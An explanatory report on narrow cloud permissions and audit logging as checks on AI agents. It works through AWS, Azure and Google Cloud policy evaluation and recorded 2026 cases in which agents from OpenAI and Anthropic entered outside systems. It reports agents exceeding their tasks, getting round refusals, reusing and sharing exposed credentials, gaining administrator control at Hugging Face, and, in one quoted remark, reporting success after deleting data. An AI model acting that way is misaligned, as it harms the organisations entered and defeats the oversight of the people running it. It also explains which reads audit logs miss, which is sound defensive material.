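# Narrow permissions and administrator monitoring as checks on AI agents' access to cloud accounts

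## What counts as unexpected access by an AI agent in a cloud account?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a database query. Organisations now run agents on cloud platforms, which rent out computing services. The largest are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Some agents have reached systems that nobody meant them to reach. Two ordinary security controls are relevant here, both based on ideas decades older than AI agents. Narrow permissions limit what the holder of a credential can do with it, and monitoring of administrator actions, settings and credential use shows what the holder has done.

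Unexpected access is access that the account's owner did not intend the agent to have or use, whatever the agent's purpose. This definition depends on the owner's intention, which no platform can check.

### Accounts, principals and requests

A cloud account is a customer's separately administered space on a platform. AWS calls this an account. The nearest equivalents are an Azure subscription together with its directory of identities (an Entra tenant), and a Google Cloud project. AWS describes an account as both a container for a customer's resources and a boundary, since nothing in one account has access to another by default. A company that keeps live customer data in one account and test systems in another has to deliberately open any path between them.

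A principal is any identity that can make requests in an account. It may be a person, a program or a role, which is a named set of permissions that a principal holds or takes on for a time. A principal made for a program is called a service account (on Azure, a service principal or managed identity). The caller presents a credential (a key, token, password or certificate) to show which principal is making the request.

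AWS's *How IAM works* describes what happens next. IAM, the AWS service that checks identities and permissions, matches the credential to a principal that the account trusts. It then evaluates the request, which names an action (such as reading or deleting), the resource, and the principal with its permissions. The request also includes the internet address it came from, the type of software that sent it, whether the connection was encrypted, and the time. IAM looks for the policies that apply, which are written rules that allow or deny stated actions on stated resources. If no policy allows the request, IAM refuses it. The main exception is the root user who opened the account, whose requests IAM generally allows. Several policies can apply to one request, and some only limit what the others can grant.

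*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, pictures this arrangement as a wall around each protected object in a multi-user computer, with a guard at the door. The guard checks whether something the visitor has matches something the guard knows, but doesn't ask what the visitor wants inside.

### Administrator actions, data reads and the audit log

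An administrator action is a request that changes the account's identities, permissions, credentials, logging or resources. A data read fetches stored content, such as a file, a database row or a secret, without changing any settings. Microsoft's *Azure control plane and data plane* makes a similar distinction based on where a request is sent. Creating a storage account is a control-plane operation, and all such operations go through Azure Resource Manager. Reading or writing the files inside is a data-plane operation, which goes to that storage account's own address. A safeguard on one kind of operation may not cover the other. For example, Microsoft describes a lock that stops users from deleting a database but still lets them delete all its data by query.

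On AWS, the corresponding terms are management events and data events. AWS's *Logging management events* lists attaching a policy to a role and setting up a new log as examples of management events. These events also include calls that only read settings, so the category is somewhat wider than administrator actions. Data events, according to AWS's *Logging data events*, include fetching, storing or deleting a file in a bucket (a named store of files) and running a function.

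The distinction matters because it affects what the platforms record. An audit log shows who requested what, when, from where, and whether the platform allowed it. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* says that configuration changes are always logged and that customers cannot turn this off. Logging of data access, which on Google Cloud includes viewing settings, is off by default for every service except BigQuery, the data warehouse, because the volume can be very large. AWS also leaves out data events unless the customer asks for them and pays extra. Its security guidance, *WKLD.07*, advises customers to turn them on for any bucket with sensitive contents, since management events do not capture reads or writes of individual files. An agent that changes a permission therefore leaves a trace almost everywhere, but one that copies files may leave none in the audit log unless someone has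 already turned on data access logging.

The name that appears in the log depends on how the owner set up the agent. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary describes the principal as the "unit of accountability" in a computer system. If an agent uses its developer's login, the two are one principal, and the log records their actions under the same name.

### Least privilege

Least privilege is the rule that a principal should hold only the permissions its work requires. Saltzer and Schroeder listed it among eight design principles, writing that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They said its main benefit was to limit the damage from an accident or error. They added that it leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege.

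Their example of different authority for different jobs is an airline. A booking clerk can make or cancel a reservation if he can supply the passenger's name. Gate staff can also print the full passenger list. The airline may want to keep that power even from an honest booking clerk, so that a police request for the list goes to a manager at the right level.

Saltzer and Schroeder were more doubtful about relying on records. They compared a system that might reliably record a breach instead of preventing it to a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock, where a thief can get at the papers but the damage to the cabinet reveals the theft. A breach of a computer usually leaves no physical damage, and a clever attacker can undo any other traces, including the stored record. A log that customers cannot disable, such as Google Cloud's record of configuration changes, partly answers that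 objection, but it does not help if nobody notices what is in it. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security firm Embroidery, says in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that OpenAI, whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems, "had all the logs but still didn't catch any of this".

### Three routes to unexpected access

On a cloud platform, a request is authorised if a policy allows it. Saltzer and Schroeder instead used "unauthorized" for any release or change of information against the wishes of the person who controls it. They thought the biggest complication was that the "intruder" might be an otherwise legitimate user of the system. Unexpected access in a cloud account is very often authorised in the platform's sense but unauthorised in theirs. The owner's policies only roughly capture what the owner wants, and the agent has done something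 that the policies allow but the owner would not have.

An organisation's own agent can gain unexpected access, without any theft or outsider involved, when its role allows more than its task requires. Paul Cragg, chief technology officer of NormCyber, told ITPro that an agent with a goal, some tools and some level of access will sometimes do something nobody intended, such as deleting data or getting round a control. In some cases it then reports that the task went fine.

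An outside developer's agent can also exceed its task during research or testing, find a working credential and use it on the account of an organisation that may never have heard of the developer. It would most likely find an exposed credential, meaning one that still works and sits where outsiders can read it, such as in a public code repository. ITPro reports a case of an agent straying, in which an OpenAI agent doing research hacked a national healthcare database in Australia. The case came to light in September 2026. An agent may also start without a credential and get in through a software flaw. Permissions then apply once it makes requests under the identity of the program it has broken into.

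An intruder may also run the agent, using a credential they stole, bought or found in a public repository. In that case, the purpose is hostile from the beginning.

The platform treats a company's reporting agent, a lost test agent and a thief's tool alike if they present the same key, because a request doesn't include its purpose. All three are the same principal, and the same policies determine what each may do. Their internet addresses and types of software may differ, and an owner can write policies that test such circumstances, but these show only where a request comes from and not why somebody sent it.

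An organisation can choose a role for its own agent and fit it to the task. It doesn't choose the role of a stray agent or an intruder's agent, which is limited only by what the credential it uses already allowed. Narrowing the permissions of known agents therefore addresses only one of the three routes. To limit the other two, the owner needs to narrow the permissions of every credential in the account, including those that belong to people and to old programs no one associates with AI.

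### How an agent differs from an ordinary program

A developer fixes the steps of an ordinary program in advance. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a phone app. Its developer picks permissions from a set list, and a reviewer can read the code to see whether the app needs each one. An agent has no such code to review, because the model decides on each tool call after seeing the result of the last one, in effect writing a new program for each task.

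This makes least privilege harder to apply, because the smallest sufficient set of permissions depends on the task, which isn't known until someone assigns it. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a user who tells an agent to comment on issue 745 on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs permission to open that one issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary, the agent needs different permissions. The agent may also revise the task on its own, for example by deciding to read another issue that the first depends on. Users would often want this, but an agent that changes its task based on what it reads can also be misled by instructions an attacker plants in the text, a technique known as prompt injection.

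Refused requests matter too, because agents can respond to them differently from ordinary programs. An ordinary program responds as its developer specified, usually by stopping or repeating the same request. An agent may retry, try a different tool, or look for another way to reach the goal, which can involve using another credential. Korman thinks the danger is small while a person is chatting with an agent but rises steeply when someone gives it a long, difficult task and leaves it unattended.

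None of this changes the permission check. An agent's request is evaluated in the same way as a payroll program's, and persistence does not get a refused request granted. Daniel Card, a security consultant whom ITPro also interviewed, calls agents "basically just computer programs able to generate dynamic code". Christodorescu and colleagues would place the limits in fixed mechanisms like this one because a model that has learned to turn down forbidden actions does so only with some probability. If it is right 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the remaining 1%. A permission check gives the same result for the same request every time. That is an advantage, but when the policy is too broad, the check just as consistently allows actions that the policy should have ruled out.

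### An example account

The following account is invented, and it will serve as the example throughout. A mid-sized retailer keeps four things in it:

- a bucket of customer records, divided into folders
- a store of secrets, which holds the database password and the key for the payment provider
- a scheduled function, a small program that the platform runs at set times, with a powerful role that can create principals and change permissions
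- a reporting agent, which must read one folder of the bucket each night and summarise the day's orders.

The reporting agent has its own service account with 40 permissions. It uses 4 of them to list the files in the folder, fetch them, decrypt them, and write a note that the run has finished. The other 36 are left over from the week when a developer was trying to get the agent to work, and they include permission to read the secrets and to replace the function's code. Even the 4 it uses are too broad, because they cover the whole bucket and the task covers one folder.

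Suppose the folder is empty because an earlier job failed. The agent has a report to produce, so it searches the rest of the bucket, finds full customer records and builds its summary from those. Or suppose the developer pasted the agent's key into a public repository, and another company's agent finds and tries it during a test. An intruder might also find the key there first and tell an agent to collect whatever the key gives access to.

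All three agents fetch the same customer file. In each request, the principal is the reporting agent, the action is fetching and the resource is the file, and the platform allows all three requests. If the retailer uses AWS with the default settings, the audit log records none of the three reads.

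## What do the recorded cases show about how agents got in and who noticed?

On 15 October 2026 the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the government's cybersecurity agency, issued an advisory, rated critical, about AI agents that had entered Indian organisations' systems (*Advisories*, CIAD-2026-0049). AI companies had told CERT-In that their models had reached live systems while doing research or being evaluated on the internet. The advisory traces the access to credentials and connection settings in application configuration and public code repositories, and to permissive cloud service roles. The agents read business records, including personal data and confidential material.

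A connection setting typically contains both a database's address and its login, so anyone who can read the configuration can often read the database too.

None of the affected organisations detected the access. In every case the AI company found it in an internal review and disclosed it. *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (Aryan, 2026) reports that most of the targeted companies were unaware of the access, but the advisory itself uses the word "none".

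CERT-In also found that agents had recovered the same exposed credential more than once and reused it in separate operations. Until somebody revokes a leaked key, any later agent that looks in the same place can find and use it.

Financial Express points out that CERT-In names no victims, AI companies, models or sectors in its advisory, and doesn't disclose how many organisations or records were involved. CERT-In also doesn't say how many cases came from a leaked credential and how many from a permissive role, so outsiders can't work out how often a narrower role would have helped.

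CERT-In calls the underlying weaknesses conventional. Those listed in Mint's *CERT-In issues critical alert after autonomous AI agents access live systems* include exposed keys, over-permissive roles, forgotten test interfaces still open to the internet, payment keys in plain text, and management pages with weak passwords. The list also covers a separate campaign in which criminals used open-source agent tools against Indian targets, so some of these weaknesses may have played no part in the stray agents' access.

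### CERT-In's advice

ETV Bharat's *CERT-In Warns of AI Agents Accessing Indian Firms' Systems, Confidential Data* (2026) gives the fullest account of the recommendations. Organisations should search for exposed credentials in source code, repositories and their full history, configuration files, build systems, client applications and cloud storage. They should replace any they find, purge them from the history and check the fix from outside. In the example account, deleting the reporting agent's key from the current file would leave it readable in earlier versions. Purging the history would not remove copies already made, so the retailer would also have to revoke the key.

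CERT-In asks for least privilege in cloud accounts and in "backend-as-a-service" products, which are hosted databases that an app on a customer's phone or browser can call directly. Any key inside such an app is effectively public, so CERT-In wants no privileged keys there and wants database rules to limit which rows each caller can see. Only authenticated callers with the right role should be able to write, and owners should test what an anonymous caller can read and write. An organisation's own agents should have a separate, short-lived identity for each run, with least privilege and connections only to the destinations they need.

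The monitoring advice includes alerts on bursts of listing requests, bulk reads and automated registrations. It also recommends keeping logs for at least 180 days, along with a tamper-resistant record of what an organisation's own agents do to production systems and data. Alerts on bulk reads make sense because the stray agents read records. But AWS and Google Cloud don't log most data reads by default, so an owner could keep logs for 180 days and still have no record of the access.

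CERT-In also tells organisations to treat an environment as compromised after any credential exposure until investigators have cleared it, and to expect repeat attempts within days or weeks. Indian organisations already have to report incidents within six hours of noticing them, according to NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says*, but this deadline doesn't help victims who haven't noticed an incident.

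Financial Express reports that CERT-In advises AI developers to test agents with made-up targets and credentials, and to stop an agent automatically if it finds or uses a credential from outside the test. CERT-In also warns against relying only on transcripts reviewed after a test has ended. However, the developers discovered the stray agents' access in India through internal reviews.

### Accounts entered with public credentials

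On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services during their attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The models used one account to relay outgoing traffic and another to store data. They only read from the other two, which played no part in the attack. OpenAI had also found "a few accounts" that models had entered during other evaluations.

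The storage account belonged to a user of a service that OpenAI calls Organization 1 in its incident report of 26 August. The agents had the account's publicly exposed credential by 9 July, and until 13 July they used the account to store attack files, responses from other systems and more credentials. One agent also added a new label to an existing repository of software images. The credential carried enough permissions for a stranger to write to the account.

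The relay may not have involved an exposed credential. OpenAI's August report describes an outbound relay inside a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company. The application required no login, and an agent broke in through a flaw. In Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), Modal says that the customer's code was vulnerable and that its own platform was not compromised. If this is the relay from the July statement, agents used exposed credentials to get into three of the four accounts.

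Agents also passed credentials to one another. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform. It then posted the credentials on an improvised message board that other agents read. CERT-In's finding about reuse may have a simpler explanation, which is that separate agents each found the same credential.

OpenAI doesn't report that any of the account owners noticed. It identified the storage account around 20 July, after an alarm in its own systems, and said on 28 July that it was notifying the services concerned.

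### Administrator control at Hugging Face

The agents got much further into Hugging Face itself. Using exposed user credentials and flaws in the platform's software, they published datasets that made production machines return their own files, including secrets and tokens. They then used a second flaw to run commands on those machines. According to OpenAI, its agents ran code on 41 production workers, the programs that process datasets.

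Hugging Face runs these workers on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across groups of machines called clusters. Kubernetes has its own principals, roles and secrets, separate from the cloud account's. Agents used the compromised workers to collect temporary cloud credentials for the role attached to each machine. One agent also used a worker's service account to read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to the clusters.

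That secret carried very wide permissions. According to the security company SecureLayer7, Hugging Face had given the tool one credential for all its clusters and tied it to system:masters, a built-in Kubernetes group with full administrator rights. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* also describes a shared credential with those rights. SecureLayer7 concludes that anyone who stole the credential had administrator rights on every cluster.

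According to OpenAI, an agent used the credential around midnight on 11 July to list about 54 cluster destinations and gained administrator-equivalent access to one cluster. Other agents soon started programs in two more clusters, and at least one of those programs had control over the underlying machine. In under 13 hours, the agents had gone from running code in one worker to having administrative and machine-level access across several clusters.

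The outcome was different in a smaller episode of the same attack, where an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved, obtained a production machine's temporary credentials. The agent could read information about that machine and the program on it, but Kubernetes denied its requests to list more of the cluster or read the cluster's secrets. Both agents had working stolen credentials, and how far each could go depended largely on the permissions attached to them. This is the clearest evidence in these cases that narrow permissions limit damage, although it is a single comparison and other agents in the attack got past similar limits by finding broader credentials.

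The agents read data and also made changes. Besides starting privileged programs, they added an outside machine to Hugging Face's private network and modified a private code repository, though none of that code reached production. A security company's analysis in SC Media, based on files the agents left in public repositories, also reports a change to a software image whose purpose the company couldn't determine. The company also found a database credential with no expiry date. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets.

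Hugging Face says the agents read five customer datasets, apparently connected with the test OpenAI was running (incident summary reproduced in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI says they also read four private code repositories.

The summary also reports about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face reconstructed them from logs that the agents had left on an outside machine, then matched them with its own logs, so the count is weak evidence of how much its own monitoring had recorded at the time. According to Fortune (2026), most of the actions failed, and the agents made every destructive request to the cloud platform as a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, took this as evidence that the agents were finding out what they could do and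 weren't trying to break things. A run of such requests is still a warning to defenders that somebody is testing what a credential permits.

Hugging Face detected the attack itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company found the intrusion "earlier this week", after the intruder had moved through several clusters over a weekend. Agents first reached a production worker on Saturday 11 July, and the last recovered action was on Monday afternoon, so Hugging Face probably took about two days to detect them. By then, the agents had had administrator access for more than a day.

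A language model that sorts security alerts had helped connect several signals. Hugging Face later changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that signals hadn't reached a responder that quickly over the weekend.

Hugging Face knew that an agent had attacked it, but not whose agent it was. On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual identity-related requests from roles in OpenAI's research systems. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the storage account, and Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of them. This led the two companies to connect their investigations.

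An alarm on the use of roles did work, but only 11 days after the agents first reached the internet, so Zack Korman's remark that OpenAI had all the logs and caught none of this is slightly too harsh. OpenAI concedes that some earlier signals could have triggered a faster response.

### Entry without a credential

In the Australian case, the agent entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without an account or password, although ITPro described the case as the hacking of a national healthcare database. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the events using emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, the agent tried the portal and found a way to make the portal's server carry out instructions sent through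 the public reporting page.

The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or credentials, deleted data or set up lasting access. Searching for leaked keys would not have kept the agent out. The permissions of the portal's own software determined what the agent's instructions could do once the server accepted them.

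The choice of what to keep on the server also limited the harm. Defence minister Richard Marles said the portal held aggregated figures on healthcare use and no individual claims, bank details or medical histories (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

The access took place early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, and TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August. OpenAI did not email Services Australia, the agency responsible, until 10 September, 84 days after the access by TechRadar's count. It sent the email to a mailbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it the next day. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September.

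Prime minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent found a way around blocks that told it "no". He said the investigation would also look at why government systems had failed to detect the breach. If the portal logged those refusals, nobody appears to have acted on them.

After OpenAI's July disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases of its own. It had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the break-ins to basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and interfaces that required no login.

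In the most serious case, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name. They extracted application and infrastructure credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.

In another case, the model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. A security company's scanner installed the package to check it, and the hidden code sent the company's credentials to the model, which used them to enter more of the company's systems. Anthropic doesn't say what permissions those credentials carried. A scanner that installs untrusted software has little obvious need for credentials for other systems, so narrower access would probably have helped.

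The third company had left credentials readable on a debug page. An internal research model exploited that weakness and also used SQL injection, which inserts database commands into an application's input. The model stopped when it identified the machine as part of a cloud account unrelated to its exercise.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic identified all three on 24 July and sent notifications on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not detected anything.

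### Comparing who noticed

| Case | Access obtained | What allowed it | Changes reported | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian organisations | Business records, including personal data | Exposed credentials and connection settings; permissive cloud roles | None | AI companies, in later reviews; no dates published |
| Four accounts at four services | Relay, storage, and two accounts read only | Public credentials; probably a software flaw for the relay | Stored files; a new image label | OpenAI; storage account found about 11 days after first known use |
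| Hugging Face | Administrator control of internal clusters; private data and code | Public user credentials, software flaws, and a shared administrator credential | New privileged programs; network and repository changes | Hugging Face, after about two days in production |
| Medicare statistics portal | Program files, settings and non-public files | A flaw in the public reporting page | A small test file | OpenAI, after nearly eight weeks; agency told after 84 days |
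| Anthropic's three organisations | Credentials, production data and further systems | Weak passwords, open interfaces, exposed or stolen credentials | No account settings | Anthropic, up to about three months later |

Hugging Face is the only victim in the table known to have detected its attack itself. That attack was also the most conspicuous, with new programs in its clusters and thousands of failed actions, whereas the Indian cases involved reading records. This may have made it easier to detect, since platforms record administrator actions more readily than data reads. But Hugging Face also had an automated system for sorting alerts and a team to respond to them, and there are too few cases to tell which difference mattered more.

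Sometimes the developer is the first to notice, and does so quickly. Infosecurity Magazine describes a test at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, in which an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. The institute's monitoring detected unusual data leaving the test system, and staff contained the incident within an hour. They were watching the agent as it worked, whereas later reviews uncovered the Indian and Medicare cases.

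CERT-In learned of its cases of stray agents from AI companies, so they might not include victims that spotted a strange login and revoked the key. Those victims would probably have recorded an ordinary intrusion, without knowing that an agent was responsible. Hugging Face did recognise that its intruder was an agent, but it might not have learned whose agent it was if OpenAI hadn't found the matching credentials. Cases that neither the victim nor the developer noticed are also missing. "None detected" therefore describes only the disclosed cases and can't be used as a detection rate for organisations in general.

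Anthropic's figures come closest to a rate. Six of its 141,006 runs were involved in the three incidents, or about one in 23,500. But these runs were cybersecurity tests at a single company, and the agents had been instructed to break into something, so the figure can't be used to estimate how likely an agent is to break into a given cloud account. After Anthropic's announcement, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. The Indian and Australian cases have since made it harder to treat the first two as isolated, but they don't provide the total number of agent runs needed to calculate a rate.

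The cases are evidence that particular weaknesses exist and recur. Exposed credentials appear in the Indian cases, in OpenAI's and in one of Anthropic's, and excessive permissions appear in India and at Hugging Face. Several victims learned of the access only because a developer kept transcripts, searched them and got in touch. An organisation can't expect such a warning when a criminal is directing the agent.

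## How does a cloud platform decide what an agent may do?

An owner who can't count on a warning has to rely on the platform to refuse requests under the owner's policies. AWS lists nine types of policy and uses six of them in its standard evaluation. An owner who overlooks one of the six can easily misjudge what a key allows.

### One request on AWS, step by step

When the retailer's reporting agent requests a customer file, AWS first checks the agent's credential. A few services skip this check for some requests. For example, S3, the file storage service, can accept anonymous callers, according to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*. AWS then collects the policies that apply to the request.

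From there, AWS (2025) gives the following order:

1. AWS starts from a refusal, which stands unless some policy allows the request.
2. It searches every applicable policy for a statement that denies the request. If it finds one, it refuses, however many other policies allow the request.
3. It checks the organisation's ceilings. Resource control policies cap what anyone can do to the resources in an account, and service control policies cap what the account's own principals can do.
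4. It checks any policy attached to the resource, such as the bucket. In some cases an allowance here settles the matter.
5. It checks the identity policies, which are attached to the principal or to a group it belongs to. If none of them allows the request, AWS refuses it.
6. It checks the principal's permissions boundary, if there is one.
7. It checks the session policy, if the credential is temporary and somebody set such a policy when requesting it.

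AWS calls the denial in step 1 implicit and the one in step 2 explicit. An implicit denial means only that no policy has allowed the request so far, and sometimes another policy can allow it. An explicit denial stands even if another policy allows the request.

### Three ceilings

A permission ceiling limits what other policies can grant, but doesn't grant any permissions itself. The widest one on AWS is the service control policy, which covers the accounts that a company has grouped into an organisation. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, it limits every user and role in a member account, including the root user and administrators with full permissions. Companies arrange their accounts in a tree, and AWS's *SCP evaluation* explains that an action is possible only if every level from the top of the tree down to the account allows it.

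When a company turns the feature on, AWS attaches a policy that allows everything, so the ceiling restricts nothing until somebody replaces that policy or adds denials. Even then, it does not apply to the roles that AWS's own services use. It also does not apply to users or roles in the management account, from which the company runs the organisation, so it does not limit an agent that runs there.

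A permissions boundary limits the permissions a single user or role can have. In an example from AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, a user called Shirley has a boundary that allows file storage, monitoring and virtual machines, and an identity policy that only lets her create other users. She can't do anything, because her boundary doesn't allow creating users and no policy grants her the services her boundary allows.

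A session policy limits what one temporary credential can do. A program can pass a session policy when it asks to take on a role, and the limit lasts until the credential it receives expires. This suits agents because the limit can change with each task while the role stays the same. But the program that starts the agent should set the policy, not the agent. If the caller passes no session policy, AWS creates a default one that doesn't restrict the role any further.

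### The rule as a formula

For permissions that come from an identity policy, the rule is:

allowed = (identity policy ∩ boundary ∩ session policy ∩ organisation ceiling) − explicit denials

Each term is a set of requests. The ∩ sign keeps only the requests that appear in every set it joins, and the minus sign removes any request that some policy explicitly denies. An unset ceiling counts as the set of all requests. In Shirley's case, the identity policy and the boundary have no request in common, so the result is empty.

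Adding a ceiling therefore can never give a principal more permissions than it had. An owner can add one to an old, untidy policy without first working out which permissions to remove, but the ceiling may also block something the agent needs.

### Policies attached to resources

The formula leaves out step 4. A bucket, a secret or an encryption key can have its own policy naming who may use it. Within one account, access is usually granted if either the identity policy or the resource policy allows it. Encryption keys and roles are stricter, because their own policies must allow the principal.

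Whether the ceilings still apply depends on whom the resource policy names. If it names a role, its grant joins the identity policy inside the brackets:

allowed = ((identity policy ∪ resource policy) ∩ boundary ∩ session policy ∩ organisation ceiling) − explicit denials

The sign ∪ combines the two sets. If the policy instead names a user, or one particular session of a role, the grant goes directly to that caller. The boundary and the session policy then limit the grant only if they explicitly deny the request, but the organisation ceiling still limits it as usual.

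AWS illustrates this with an employee called Nikhil, whose boundary doesn't mention the service that stores secrets. He can still read a secret if the policy on that secret names him. But he can't write to a bucket of logs, even though its policy names him, because his boundary explicitly denies all actions on that bucket. The retailer might wrongly assume that its reporting agent can't read the database password because the agent's boundary doesn't mention it. To be sure the agent can't read the password, the retailer should explicitly deny it access.

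### Requests from another account

If the principal belongs to one account and the resource to another, AWS evaluates the request in both, and both must allow it. AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic* follows a developer, Carlos, who tries to save a file to another account's bucket of production logs. The request fails because his own account explicitly denies him access to any log bucket. His next request, to the main production bucket, succeeds because his identity policy allows it and the bucket's policy names his role.

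An outside agent that uses its developer's own AWS account therefore can't access the retailer's resources unless the retailer's policies allow that account. This protection no longer applies if the agent finds the retailer's key and uses it. AWS then treats the agent as the retailer's own principal and makes only the single-account evaluation, even if the agent is running on another company's machines.

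The organisation's two limits on permissions also apply differently to accounts outside the organisation. A service control policy covers only principals from the organisation's own accounts, so if a bucket policy grants access to an outside account, the service control policy on the bucket's account doesn't restrict that access. A resource control policy does, because it applies to the resource no matter who makes the request.

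### Conditions

A policy statement can include conditions, which restrict it to requests made in certain circumstances. With conditions, AWS can treat two requests differently even when the principal, action and resource are the same. They are therefore the main way for a policy to block requests made with a copied key without also blocking the key's owner.

| Condition | When it stops a copied key | What it doesn't stop |
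|---|---|---|
| Public internet address | The caller is outside the listed addresses | A request sent from a listed address |
| Private network | The request comes from outside the named network | An agent on a machine inside the network |
| Time | The caller tries outside the permitted hours | The same request during those hours |
| Tags, which are labels on principals and resources | The resource lacks the required label | Use of correctly labelled resources, since the caller also gets the principal's labels |
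| Encrypted connection | The caller connects without encryption | A caller who uses encryption, as ordinary tools do |

Only the two network conditions reveal much about where a key is being used. Tags narrow what a thief can reach, and the encryption condition protects data as it crosses the network. Tags depend on careful labelling. Their values are case-sensitive, so a denial for resources tagged "Production" doesn't cover one tagged "production".

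Network conditions are easy to get wrong. A request sent through a private entry point from the customer's own network doesn't include a public address, so the owner has to test for the private network instead. Some legitimate requests also come from AWS services acting for the customer. AWS describes a policy that refuses every address outside a list and so stops the virtual machine service from decrypting a customer's disk.

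The owner can write a more precise rule for temporary credentials that AWS delivers to a virtual machine. According to AWS, each request signed with such a credential identifies the network where AWS delivered the credential. A policy can reject requests from any other network, and can also tie the credential to the machine's private address. In an attack like the one on Hugging Face, where agents collected machines' temporary credentials, this would block requests made with a credential copied to an outside machine, but not commands that an agent ran on the original machine.

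A rule meant to require a second login factor, such as a code from a phone, can still let through requests made with long-term keys, which people tend to leave in repositories. These requests contain no information about a second factor, so a rule that denies only requests marked "false" for it does not block them. AWS recommends a version that also denies requests without the marking, but warns that it can break programs that rely on long-term keys. Choosing "MFA required" in AWS's visual policy editor produces a rule that still accepts these keys.

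AWS policies can also check what software the caller is using. The caller supplies that information and can falsify it, so AWS warns against using it to keep out unauthorised parties.

Some newer conditions apply more directly to agents. AWS runs servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and marks the requests that those servers forward to its other services. An owner can deny deletions that come through the servers but allow the same person to delete files directly. This is useful for an organisation's own agents only if they have no other route to AWS, because an agent with a key and a command line can call AWS directly, and its requests then look like anyone else's.

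### Azure and Google Cloud

On Azure, an owner grants access through role assignments. Each one links a principal to a role at a particular scope, which may be a single resource, a resource group, a subscription or a group of subscriptions. The permissions from a principal's assignments add up, and an assignment at a wider scope applies to everything inside it. If the reporting agent can already change anything in a subscription, giving it a read-only role on one file store does not reduce its access. To do that, the owner has to remove or narrow the wider assignment.

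Google Cloud also passes grants downwards, from the organisation to its folders, then to projects and the resources in them. It combines them with two kinds of restriction. Google Cloud evaluates all the policies at once but describes the logic in three stages:

- Principal access boundary policies limit which resources a principal is eligible to reach. If one applies and doesn't include the resource, or if the platform can't evaluate it, the platform refuses access.
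- Deny policies block stated permissions for stated principals. They attach to a project, folder or organisation, and everything below inherits them.
- Allow policies grant roles. The principal needs a grant on the resource itself or on something above it.

In the notation used for AWS, the result is (allow policies ∩ principal access boundary) − deny policies, including inherited policies. The principal access boundary is narrower than the AWS permissions boundary because it concerns which resources a principal can reach and covers only certain permissions. Allow policies can also have conditions, although Google Cloud's *Understanding allow policies* notes that some services don't accept them. It also notes that access changes take time to spread, so a permission may keep working for a while after the owner removes it.

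Because of inheritance, the level of a grant matters as much as its content. Suppose the retailer ran its systems on Google Cloud, with one folder holding three projects and four buckets in each project. If the retailer grants the reporting agent a file-reading role on the orders bucket, the agent can read only that bucket. The same role on the project covers four buckets, and on the folder it covers all 12. Google Cloud explains that a role on a container also gives access to the resources inside it, so an agent with the role on the project or folder could also read any bucket somebody added there later. A person who checked only the new bucket's allow policy wouldn't find the grant.

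In AWS, by contrast, the limits a company sets on its tree of accounts pass down the tree and can only narrow access. An identity policy alone doesn't grant access to resources in other accounts. The comparable mistake in AWS is to write an asterisk where the policy should name a resource. The permission then applies to every resource of that kind in the account.

### The 40 permissions, worked through

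In the example account, the reporting agent has 40 permissions and uses 4. Suppose 12 of the other 36 are for virtual machines and message queues, 6 are for secrets, 8 are for functions, and 10 allow further actions on the bucket, such as deleting files.

The retailer, which uses AWS, creates a role with the same 40 permissions. Each night a launcher program takes on the role and hands the agent a temporary credential. The retailer adds three limits. Its organisation ceiling excludes virtual machines and message queues, which the retailer doesn't use. The role's boundary allows only access to the bucket, decryption and the note that the run has finished. The launcher passes a session policy that allows only the 4 actions the agent uses and restricts listing and fetching to the orders folder.

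| Request | 40 permissions alone | With organisation ceiling | With boundary added | With session policy added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a file from the orders folder | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Fetch a customer record from another folder | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Delete an order file | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Read the database password | Allowed | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
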